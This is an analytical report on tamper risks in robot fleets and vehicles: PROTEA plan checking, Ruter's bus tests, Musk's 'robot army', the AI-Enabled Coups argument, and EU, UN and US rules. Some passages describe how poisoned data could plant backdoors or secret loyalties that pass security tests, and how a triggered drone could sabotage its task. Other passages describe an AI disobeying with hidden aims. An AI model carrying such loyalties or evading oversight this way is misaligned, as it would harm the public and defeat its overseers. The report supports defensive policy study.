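Roboticists disagree about how strict safety standards for humanoids should be, partly because they lack established tests. The Information reports that work on industrial standards has exposed the rift. Prather writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that an 18-month study by the engineering body IEEE called for new ways to test stability and falls. A strict rule based on a poor test could block a useful robot without making anyone safer, but each maker would decide what counts as a safe fall if the rule were too loose.

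Existing standards do not fully cover self-balancing robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has a committee draft, ISO 25785-1, for self-balancing robots in industry. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reported in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

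There is a separate dispute over home robots. ISO is revising its standard for personal care robots, and Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that the proposal sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) says the proposal covers how to identify hazards and assess risks. The proposal would leave much of the judgement to the maker, which is a weakness if the person tampering with the robot runs the company.

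Tampering has received less attention than falls and collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity or standards.

### Checking a robot's plan step by step

A robot can do the wrong job while staying within its speed and distance limits. A household robot, for example, could pour detergent into a coffee maker slowly and at a safe distance from everyone. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard that checks for such harm in the written plans that some robots follow.

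The safeguard first removes objects that have nothing to do with the plan from its description of the room. A language model then labels each action safe or unsafe, using the current state of the remaining objects and a list of earlier actions. If the label is "safe", a second request to the model updates the description. Otherwise, the robot stops. The safeguard tracks earlier steps because an action's safety can depend on them. Throwing away a box is harmless, for example, unless the robot put somebody's medicine in it a few steps earlier, as in Popular Science's account of the system.

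To test PROTEA, the team took 750 household plans from a simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. The harmful steps were consecutive in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones. The team compared PROTEA with a simpler method that showed the language model the whole plan and the whole room at once.

In the table, *recall* is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and *precision* is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

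| Language model used as judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

With these three models, PROTEA raised more false alarms and caught about the same share of harmful plans. Because the models judged one action at a time, they flagged too many actions, such as a robot walking towards a rubbish bin or throwing away clean towels.

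PROTEA also helped three other models. With the simpler method, Llama 3.3 had caught 79% of harmful plans, Mixtral 53% and Phi-4 51%. Removing irrelevant objects raised these models' recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans, and PROTEA's step-by-step checks gave the best results. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better with either method.

PROTEA's false alarms would be a serious problem in daily use. If half of the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures imply that PROTEA flagged about 43% of harmless plans, compared with 7% for the simpler method. At that rate, in a home where one plan in 1,000 was harmful, PROTEA would stop the robot for about 427 harmless plans and one harmful plan in every 1,000, so the owner would probably switch it off.

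Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy and knows the true state of the room. An insider who could plant a backdoor in the planner, as in the MuTRAP experiment, might be able to alter the judge as well, unless different people controlled it. The team also wrote the harmful plans themselves, so the results do not show how well PROTEA catches the output of a backdoored planner. They showed that a real robot arm could carry out a harmful plan by throwing medicine in a bin, but did not measure how often the safeguard would prevent this.

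PROTEA also cannot check what the learned controller does after the judge approves a step. If the written plan is to put a bowl on a plate and a backdoor makes the arm pick up a cup instead, the plan is still harmless. Stopping that requires monitoring the robot's movements.

### A stop function that no update can change

At Tesla's AI Day in 2022, Elon Musk described a more drastic safeguard for Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. Not Tesla App's *Everything we know about Optimus, the Tesla Robot* says the plans included a local control chip that could turn the robot off and had no connection to the internet. Musk compared it to a stop button or remote control. The chip would be read-only memory (ROM), which an ordinary software update can't change. There appears to be no public evidence that Tesla has built it.

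If it worked as described, the chip would protect people near the robot even from Tesla's own update server. An executive who ordered a harmful update could not use it to remove the stop function from robots that customers already had. But the company could not repair a flaw in the chip remotely, and someone would still have to be close to the robot to use the stop function. Turning the robot off could make it fall, so the chip would need to start a controlled stop, which is much harder to get right permanently before the robot leaves the factory.

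## How few people control a fleet of robots?

At many companies, two people could probably change the behaviour of every robot in the fleet if one is an executive who can overrule the safeguards and the other is an engineer who knows how to alter the controller. One person may be enough at a start-up where the founder also writes the software. This is an estimate, because robot makers do not normally publish who holds their signing keys or administrator accounts. The best evidence on how far such power reaches comes from buses and cars that their makers can update remotely.

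### Whom to count

The relevant number is the size of the smallest group of people who could, by acting together, get a particular change onto every robot in the fleet. The count should include only people who know what the change is for, because nobody else has a reason to object.

Suppose the head of a delivery-robot company orders a cut in the penalty for passing close to people, from 1 to 0.4, saying customers find the robots slow. An engineer makes the edit, a colleague approves it, and two keyholders sign the new controller. Five people took part, but only the executive knew of any other purpose, so the number of knowing participants is one. If the executive wants a backdoor instead, the number is two, because the engineer who trains it has to know. The colleague and the keyholders may not know, since they can't read the weights.

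People can have three kinds of power over a fleet.

| Kind of power | Who has it | What it allows | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Holders of signing keys and administrator accounts | Sending new weights or settings to the robots | A second required approval; checks on the robot itself |
| Corporate | The chief executive, directors and large shareholders | Ordering a change, dismissing people who refuse, rewriting the approval rules | Other directors and shareholders; staff who refuse or report it |
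| State | The government of a country where the maker operates | Ordering the company to act, or blocking its exports and services | Courts; customers who can cut their robots off from the maker |

A safeguard against one kind of power may not work against another. Dividing a signing key among several people prevents an administrator from signing code alone, but does little to constrain an executive who chooses the keyholders.

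An executive can also keep asking until somebody agrees. Suppose 20 engineers each have the skill and access to make a harmful change, and each would refuse with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would agree is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

With five engineers, the chance that at least one is willing would be 23%. A larger staff therefore makes it easier to find a willing engineer, although everyone who refuses is a potential witness.

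### How many machines one company can reach

Anyone who could get a harmful change into a software release at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, could reach thousands of cars. Nearly 2,900 Waymo cars were under federal scrutiny in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo had issued a software fix because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, but reports of the problem continued, and regulators were investigating whether the fix had worked. Nobody has suggested that the problem was caused by sabotage.

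City buses are simpler than robots and have human drivers, but the public figures on who makes them are better. Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, says it has more than 10% of the global bus market, according to The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, runs about 300 Yutong buses. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses, or 22%, came from factories in China.

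Bussmagasinet's *Norge* (2026) reports Norwegian transport ministry figures on buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation, which in practice means China. Their share of new buses rose from zero in 2018 to 41% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. They now make up about 2,400, or 19%, of the 12,603 buses registered.

The 19% covers several manufacturers, so no single company could reach all of these buses. The figure better measures exposure to state power, because one government could pressure all the manufacturers at once. According to Világgazdaság's *Erre jobb, ha figyel Magyarország* (2026), Norway's ministry names China as the most important risk but stresses that nobody has proved malicious Chinese interference. The ministry also worries about export restrictions, interrupted services and parts shortages, any of which could disable much of the fleet without anyone tampering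 with its software.

A count of manufacturers can also leave out a supplier that several of them share. Experts working with Ruter found security flaws in a Chinese software update platform whose clients included Yutong, and the platform's owner has since fixed them. Similarly, four Unitree robot models had the same firmware flaw, and companies that have never dealt with each other may fine-tune the same base model. A customer who buys robots from three brands may still depend on one small team at a shared supplier.

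Remote access of this kind is normal for modern vehicles. The Australian security company Fortify Labs was commissioned to simulate a carmaker's access to a vehicle and show how someone could abuse it, using a BYD pickup that Fortify Labs owned. The company reports in *BYD Shark 6* (2026) that manufacturers can access their vehicles remotely, run individual commands and send updates. It assumed this access and did not try to show how an outsider might gain it.

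BYD objected that a "hacker" had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). If so, the demonstration is weak evidence of what BYD's staff could do remotely. It does not show that anyone at BYD has abused the company's access, and Fortify Labs does not claim it does.

### What the Norwegian bus test found

In 2025 Ruter tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them, to examine what their makers could access. One was a new Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter published the results in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

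The Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, but the VDL bus could not. Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. This access included the system that controls the battery and power supply, which Yutong could reach through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures.

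Fortune (2025) went further, reporting that the test showed the manufacturer could remotely turn the buses off. Ruter established that the connection existed and inferred what someone could do with it, but its account does not describe anyone stopping a bus remotely.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said no physical connection links the bus's communications unit to its steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates cover comfort, displays and diagnostics.

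Part of this reply does not address Ruter's finding. Ruter never said that Yutong could steer a bus, and a bus that loses power stops whether or not anyone can access its brakes. But Ruter and Yutong do disagree about whether updates can affect the power supply. Ruter's account is stronger for being based on tests of an actual bus, while Yutong knows the design better but has an interest in denying the risk. A public test in which Yutong tried to stop a bus at Ruter's request would settle most of the dispute.

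Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also thought a remote shutdown of Yutong buses was "technically possible" but had no evidence that anyone had carried one out, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *İngiltere'de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*. The site says Britain has about 700 Yutong electric buses. Singapore's transport authority says its existing Yutong buses do not accept over-the-air updates and that nobody can control them remotely. How much access a maker has therefore depends on the version a customer buys as well as the brand.

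The accounting firm EY reached a similar conclusion when it later assessed electric buses from seven Chinese and European makers for Movia, which runs bus services around Copenhagen. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that EY found real but manageable risks from remote connections, software updates and advanced driver assistance, and no evidence that the Chinese buses were generally less secure.

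Ruter responded by taking back some control. Each Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter can easily isolate the bus. It can also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus. Anyone at Yutong who wanted to stop Oslo's buses would then need an accomplice at Ruter, or an update that looked harmless to Ruter's inspectors.

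The second route would be easier with a learned controller, because an inspector cannot read a new weights file to see what it does. The operator could still test the file on a few robots before releasing it to the rest. Ruter's experts compare today's buses to a 2016 car and warn that the risk will grow as buses gain more driver assistance and autonomy. A more integrated vehicle will also be harder to cut off.

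### Musk's "robot army"

While answering a question about the Optimus humanoid robot on a Tesla conference call on 22 October 2025, Elon Musk explained why he wanted a new share award worth up to $1 trillion. He was worried that he would build an "enormous robot army" and then lose his position. He said he wanted "a strong influence" over the robots rather than control. Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla's robot army*, which prints the remarks and is openly hostile to Musk, reports that he then owned about 13% of Tesla and would be more comfortable with about 25%.

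Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025, with more than 75% of the votes cast in favour. Musk receives the shares in stages if Tesla meets its targets, so the vote did not immediately give him 25%.

Musk presents his request for more votes as protection against control by people who don't understand the company. Many index funds follow the voting recommendations of two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. In his view, these firms effectively control any company that index funds largely own. A founder with more votes could also resist investors who wanted to sell robots before they were safe. Musk has said that he wants enough votes for influence, but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

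Electrek sees a company becoming dependent on one man. It notes that Musk had previously cited safety as his reason for wanting influence over AI, but did not mention it in this answer. It also argues that anyone who controls an army has to be removable.

The extra shares would make Musk harder to remove. Suppose all shareholders vote and a simple majority of shares decides. If Musk has 13%, his opponents need just over 50 of the other 87 percentage points, or about 57% of the remaining shares. If he has 25%, they need just over 50 of the other 75, or about 67%. Small shareholders often don't vote. If holders of only 70% of the other shares voted, his opponents would need about 61% of those votes in the first case and 74% in the second. Shareholders could still remove him if he had 25%, but only if most other large shareholders turned against him.

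As chief executive, Musk can tell an engineer to change a reward function whether he owns 25% of the company or none of it. The extra votes would matter afterwards, when directors and shareholders decided whether to keep him. They might also matter beforehand, because an engineer who thinks he will soon be gone has more reason to refuse.

Removing a chief executive takes weeks or months, but an update can reach a fleet in hours. Limits built into the robots would therefore protect people better against a sudden order than any way of dividing votes. Musk described one such limit in 2022, a read-only chip that can stop the robot.

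Musk was also talking about a future fleet. Electrek notes that people remotely operated the Optimus robots at a major Tesla event, and that much of a later kung-fu routine appeared scripted.

### Power that no longer needs people

Musk's phrase sounds like science fiction, but some researchers take the underlying worry seriously. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It has four steps:

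- Anyone who seizes power over a country needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse.
- Sufficiently advanced AI systems and robots could do these people's jobs.
- The machines would obey whoever controls their training or instructions, and would not refuse on grounds of conscience unless somebody had designed them to.
- Few people control the most advanced systems, so a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

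The example of the 20 engineers shows why the first step matters. If each engineer has a 5% chance of being willing, a plan that needs only one of them has a 64% chance of finding one. If it needs ten, the chance is about 1 in 90 million. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but real soldiers follow orders and watch what their comrades do, which is why coups sometimes succeed. Still, when a plan needs many people, each of them has a chance to refuse or raise the alarm, and a plan that relies on machines could avoid that risk.

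Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a small group might use AI to gain power. Political or military leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems such as military robots, which could pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. A few officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

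A secret loyalty would need a far more capable model than most of today's robot controllers. The Booster T1's walking controller, for example, has no information about who owns the robot or who runs the country. A robot's secret loyalty would more likely be in the language model that plans its tasks. Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker could plant a secret loyalty the same way as an ordinary backdoor. The kind of poisoned data that gives today's models a simple bias might make a more capable one scheme to advance the attacker's interests.

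They also suspect that planting such a loyalty would take precise changes to a model's behaviour. If so, an outsider who scatters poisoned text on the internet might not manage it. An insider would have a better chance, because most of the data companies use in later stages of training are private.

Sabotaged robots could help a coup succeed without attacking anyone. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a particular marker, and then fails to engage its target. A group planning a coup might need only some loyal people of its own and a fleet of guard robots that stood aside.

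Banerjee and Aarne treat executives as insiders who deserve particular scrutiny. If a company suddenly gained a large lead in AI, its leaders could face unprecedented temptation or pressure to make the system serve them. A chief executive might then use it to influence public debate, or deploy AI agents that put the executive's interests ahead of the public's. Banerjee and Aarne also note that organisations already enforce loyalty in milder ways, such as through a news network's editorial policy, so the line between a legitimate instruction and a corrupt one is not always clear. In robotics, concealment is a useful test, because a company that openly tells its robots to favour its own products is behaving differently from an executive who hides a preference from customers and directors.

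Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior researchers as well as executives, because junior researchers work directly with the training data and weights and their actions attract less attention inside the company. They consider insiders moderately likely to attempt an attack and governments the most likely. These are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and the two groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee.

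### Remedies and objections

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

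Several objections concern how soon the argument could apply. It assumes machines that can replace soldiers and officials, but the robot arms in the backdoor experiments often failed at ordinary tabletop tasks. Robots also need people to charge, repair and transport them, and those people can refuse. This objection will weaken if robots take over that work, but for now, controlling a fleet's software is not enough to control the fleet.

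A group that controlled one company's robots might still face police, soldiers and rival systems that it did not control. This argument is strong if capabilities are spread fairly evenly, but weak if a single project has a large lead.

The AI might also disobey. It could pursue aims of its own or have a hidden loyalty to somebody else, and a person who had used AI to replace human supporters would have few people left to check what it was doing. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it also endangers everyone else, because an attempted coup could end with nobody in control of the machines.

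The remedies also have drawbacks. Sharing a powerful system with more groups makes it harder for one of them to dominate, but gives more people the chance to misuse it. Audits for secret loyalties are limited by the available methods, which are immature. Rules built into an AI system restrain an executive only if the executive cannot quietly remove them.

Of the remedies, buying from several suppliers is the closest to an actual government proposal. In August 2026 Norway's transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, said the country must not become too dependent on one supplier or one country for its buses, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). The government wants to let public buyers depart from the zero-emission requirement for buses when necessary for security, which could mean buying diesel buses. The consultation runs until 19 November.

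Suppose each robot supplier has a 5% chance of sending out a tampered controller at some point. A city that buys its whole fleet from one supplier has a 5% chance that every robot is affected. If it divides the fleet equally among four independent suppliers, the chance that at least one sends out a tampered controller is

1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5%

while the chance that all four do is 0.05^4, or 1 in 160,000. The average share of tampered robots is 5% either way. The city has swapped a small risk of losing everything for a larger risk of losing about a quarter.

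That trade-off is usually worthwhile for buses or guard robots, because a city can cope without a quarter of them. It is less attractive if one tampered robot could kill somebody. The reasoning no longer holds if all four suppliers use the same base model or update platform.

Diversity also costs money. Movia calculated in 2025 that avoiding Chinese electric buses would add 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year to the cost of its services.

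### What central control is good for

The access that would let a few people harm a fleet also lets them repair it. Unitree, for example, corrected a flaw in its cloud service for every robot at once. The maker of Ruter's VDL buses cannot disable them over the air, but a technician would have to visit each bus to fix a dangerous software flaw.

Suppose a flaw would cause one injury a day across a fleet of 10,000 robots. If a central update reached every robot within two days, there would be about two injuries, or fewer if most robots received it early. If technicians updated 100 robots a day, the work would take 100 days, and there would be about 50 injuries as the number of unrepaired robots fell steadily. Central updates would be the worse choice only if the expected harm from abuse exceeded the harm prevented by many such repairs. Nobody has good figures for the chance of abuse, but flaws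 are common.

Openly published models make customers less dependent on one company. Outsiders can examine the weights, and a customer can keep a working copy if the supplier goes bankrupt or falls out with the customer's government. Lee Der-Horng, a transport researcher at Zhejiang University, told The Straits Times that buyers should ask whether they could keep operating if their relationship with a supplier broke down.

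But anyone with a copy of an open model can remove its restrictions or train new behaviour into it, and no company can recall the altered copies. An open model can also concentrate power, because a backdoor like the one Zhou and colleagues planted could reach everyone who builds on the same weights.

A customer can keep the benefits of central repair while limiting the maker's power. The maker would still write and sign each update, but the robots would install it only after the customer approved it. Yutong says it already asks operators for approval, but a bus that cannot install updates without approval would offer more protection than a promise to ask. EY recommended that Movia be able to restrict or disconnect functions in an emergency, for instance by removing a bus's SIM card. A warehouse could do the same with its robots if they can still balance, stop and avoid people without a connection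 to their maker.

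## What do laws and standards require against tampering?

From January 2027, European law will require robot makers to protect safety-critical software from deliberate corruption, and UN rules already require vehicle makers to plan for insider attacks. But none of the main rules for robots or vehicles requires a second person to approve changes to a controller's weights or training data, and none directly stops an owner from ordering such changes. American law mostly punishes saboteurs after they act or keeps out foreign products.

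### Machinery sold in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most robots. It replaces a 2006 directive that had no section on tampering. The duties fall on the manufacturer, even if the company builds robots only for its own warehouses.

A manufacturer must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them "adequately" against accidental or intentional corruption. The robot must be able to show which safety software is installed. It must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, which includes changes made by an authorised engineer as well as those made by an intruder.

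A narrower requirement is that control systems withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". The Regulation's definitions do not specify who counts as a third party, and a manufacturer could argue that its own employees do not count.

The robot must also allow a log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after sale, with each entry kept available for five years. The log is only for national authorities that give reasons for their request, so this rule gives customers no right to read it.

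If the delivery-robot engineer cuts the penalty for passing close to people and the retrained controller reaches robots in March 2027, the robots should record that their software changed. They will not record the change to the penalty, because the reward function stays on the company's computers. The five-year log might not even list the new weights if the manufacturer classes only the separate safety controller as safety software.

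The manufacturer carries out its own risk assessment and decides what protection is adequate. If current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer only has to get as close as possible. It could reasonably claim that this exception applies to finding backdoors in weights.

A customer who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, so the manufacturer's own planned updates do not count, even if they make the robot more dangerous. The original safety requirements still apply to the product.

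National market surveillance authorities enforce the Regulation and can have unsafe products withdrawn or recalled. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must check a few categories, including safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for the military or police, including the robots that would matter most in a coup.

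### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements, which include most robots. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in a product or when a severe incident affects the product's security (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*).

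The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the flaw or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The duty to report active exploitation does not cover a flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated, like those Laflamme found in the G1 EDU. Malicious code in an update can count as a severe incident, whether an employee or an outsider put it there. The engineer's cut to the penalty is harder to classify. An authorised person made it and a colleague may have approved it, so the manufacturer might regard it as a bad design decision rather than a security incident.

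The Act's other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle flaws throughout a product's operational life, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC Ireland. Products will also have to protect their programs and settings against changes the *user* has not authorised. Users must be able to turn off automatic security updates.

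These requirements could partly protect a warehouse from a robot maker's management. The extent of the protection depends on what "authorised" means in practice, because a customer who accepted all future updates in a sales contract may have authorised a harmful one. A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

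### Data poisoning and the postponed AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components, attacks that researchers have demonstrated on robot arms. Such components would include a base model like the one Zhou and colleagues altered before release. However, the Article's general duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties", so, as with the Machinery Regulation, it is unclear whether that duty covers employees.

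Article 15 will not apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The same law moved machinery into a group of products exempt from most of the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, notes that a machine maker should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they do, robot makers have a general duty to protect critical data from corruption but no explicit rule on poisoned demonstrations. This gap could last about 18 months from January 2027.

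Even then, a learned controller may not count as high-risk. Under the amended definition, an AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. A humanoid's walking controller could meet the second condition, because a failure could make the robot fall on somebody. But a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an independent assessment. A manufacturer may therefore be able to keep the learned controller outside the new requirements by leaving every safety function to a conventional safety controller.

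### One robot under three laws

Consider a humanoid that a company sells to warehouses over several years. The date of sale determines which of the three laws protect it:

- A robot sold in late 2026 falls under the old machinery directive, and its manufacturer must report attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act.
- One sold in March 2027 must also protect its critical software and record changes to it.
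- One sold in January 2028 must also meet the full security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
- One sold after 2 August 2028 must meet the new AI requirements too, if it counts as high-risk.

If somebody uses a stolen account to plant a backdoor in the 2027 robot's weights, each robot should have a record that its weights changed, and the manufacturer must report the incident once it learns of it. If a remote operator instead poisoned 20 demonstrations before training, the backdoor would be in the officially approved controller from the start. The robot's logs would contain no record of an intervention, and the manufacturer would have nothing to report until someone discovered the backdoor.

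### Cars and buses

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a road-vehicle regulation from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), lists "abuse of privileges by staff (insider attack)" among the threats to the servers that communicate with vehicles. It also lists stolen signing keys, deleted logs and software altered before an otherwise secure update. This last threat resembles tampering with a learned controller during training.

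Before a manufacturer can get a new type of vehicle approved, it needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, which is valid for up to three years. It must also submit a risk assessment covering every listed threat. The national approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures. It must refuse approval if the assessment is incomplete. The manufacturer must then report on attacks at least once a year, and the authority can withdraw the certificate.

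This is stronger evidence than a company's own promise, but the manufacturer still identifies the risks and chooses "proportionate" measures. The Regulation requires security controls on the servers to minimise the risk from insiders, but it doesn't specify a two-person rule. It also relies on the manufacturer to protect the vehicle, so a bus maker with the kind of access that Ruter found would be assessing risks including those from its own staff.

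UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to protect software updates from manipulation, keep records of the software on each vehicle type, and check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to those authorities, so someone outside the company sees some changes before they reach the road.

The EU has applied both regulations to all new cars and buses since July 2024. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind them, so they do not bind Waymo's American fleet. A small delivery robot on a pavement is normally not legally a road vehicle, so the machinery rules apply instead.

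### Factory standards

A technical standard is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. If the EU officially lists the standard, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete installation. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only as far as it affects the robot's safety. The manufacturer and the company that installs the robot assess the threats and choose the protection. As BSI noted, the standard doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving from place to place.

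IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems. It defines four levels of protection, from guarding against casual misuse to guarding against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The factory's owner decides which level each part of the plant needs. Other parts cover how suppliers develop products and handle security updates, and independent bodies can certify both suppliers and products.

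At the highest level, the control system must support *dual approval* for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. This is the closest any of these documents comes to a two-person rule, but it covers actions in a running plant, such as an operator's command to open a valve. It would not require a second engineer to approve a reward weight or a set of demonstrations at the robot's manufacturer, and a factory that chose a lower level would not need dual approval.

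### The United States: punishment and import bans

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending it a program or command. The law applies to employees as well as intruders, as the Eaton case shows. It does not require safeguards against such damage, and prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. Intent is easier to prove for a kill switch than for a reduced penalty in a reward function, which could have an innocent explanation.

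Other American rules restrict products by origin. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars cars with certain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. Manufacturers and importers must declare that they comply. The rule covers passenger vehicles, not heavy trucks or city buses.

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. Jacobs's *The US just banned Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters* reports that the FCC's reasons included the risk that somebody could use the robots for spying or control them remotely. The FCC did not name a country, but Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) reported that it was expected to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers.

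The ban covers only models that the FCC had not yet authorised, and robots already in use can stay, although the FCC has the power to revoke existing authorisations. *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chinese companies made 90% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 and that the United States was their largest foreign market. The ban will therefore do little about the machines that researchers have already shown to be vulnerable.

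Two bills would go further in some respects. U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* would prohibit federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by certain foreign companies. The GUARD Act would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries. Products with unacceptable risks, such as backdoors that allow remote disruption, would go on the FCC's list of banned equipment, according to the House Select Committee on China.

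Restrictions like these can reduce a foreign government's power over robots in American warehouses, but they do nothing to stop an engineer or chief executive at an American manufacturer from tampering with its robots. Reviews under the GUARD Act might identify which foreign products someone has tampered with, which a ban cannot do, but reviewers would need better methods for examining weights than those now available.

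### State AI laws and whistleblowers

Since January 2026, California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or theft by people inside or outside the company. Developers must also follow what they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not prescribe particular controls, so a developer could comply without a two-person rule.

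SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a robot that walks too close to people would not qualify.

Most robot companies are outside the law anyway. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. OpenVLA builds on a language model with 7 billion weights that learned from about 2 trillion pieces of text. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each piece:

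6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22

That is about 1/1,200 of the threshold, and fine-tuning on robot data adds comparatively little. A developer that builds robots on its own frontier model could be covered, but the small walking controller inside the robot would not be.

The EU's whistleblower directive is more useful to a robotics engineer because it protects workers who report breaches of product safety law, regardless of the model's size. An engineer who refused an order to remove a safety limit could report it to an authority without having to show that dozens of people might die.

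### Where the rules leave gaps

The table compares the rules as they apply to tampering.

| Rule | Who is bound | What it covers | Are insiders included? | Proof required | Enforcement and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Robot makers | Corruption of safety-critical software and data | Partly; one duty mentions only third parties | Risk assessment, change evidence, five-year log | National authorities; 20 January 2027 |
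| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Exploited flaws, severe incidents, unauthorised changes | Yes, for incidents the maker recognises | Incident reports; later, a security assessment | National authorities; reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery | Makers of high-risk machines | Expected to include data and model poisoning | Unclear until the Commission writes them | Expected to include quality management and logs | National authorities; by 2 August 2028 |
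| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle makers | Attacks on vehicles, servers, keys and updates | Yes, by name | Risk assessment, tests, yearly reports | Approval authorities; in force |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle makers | Manipulated or unrecorded updates | Not by name | Certified update process, version records | Approval authorities; in force |
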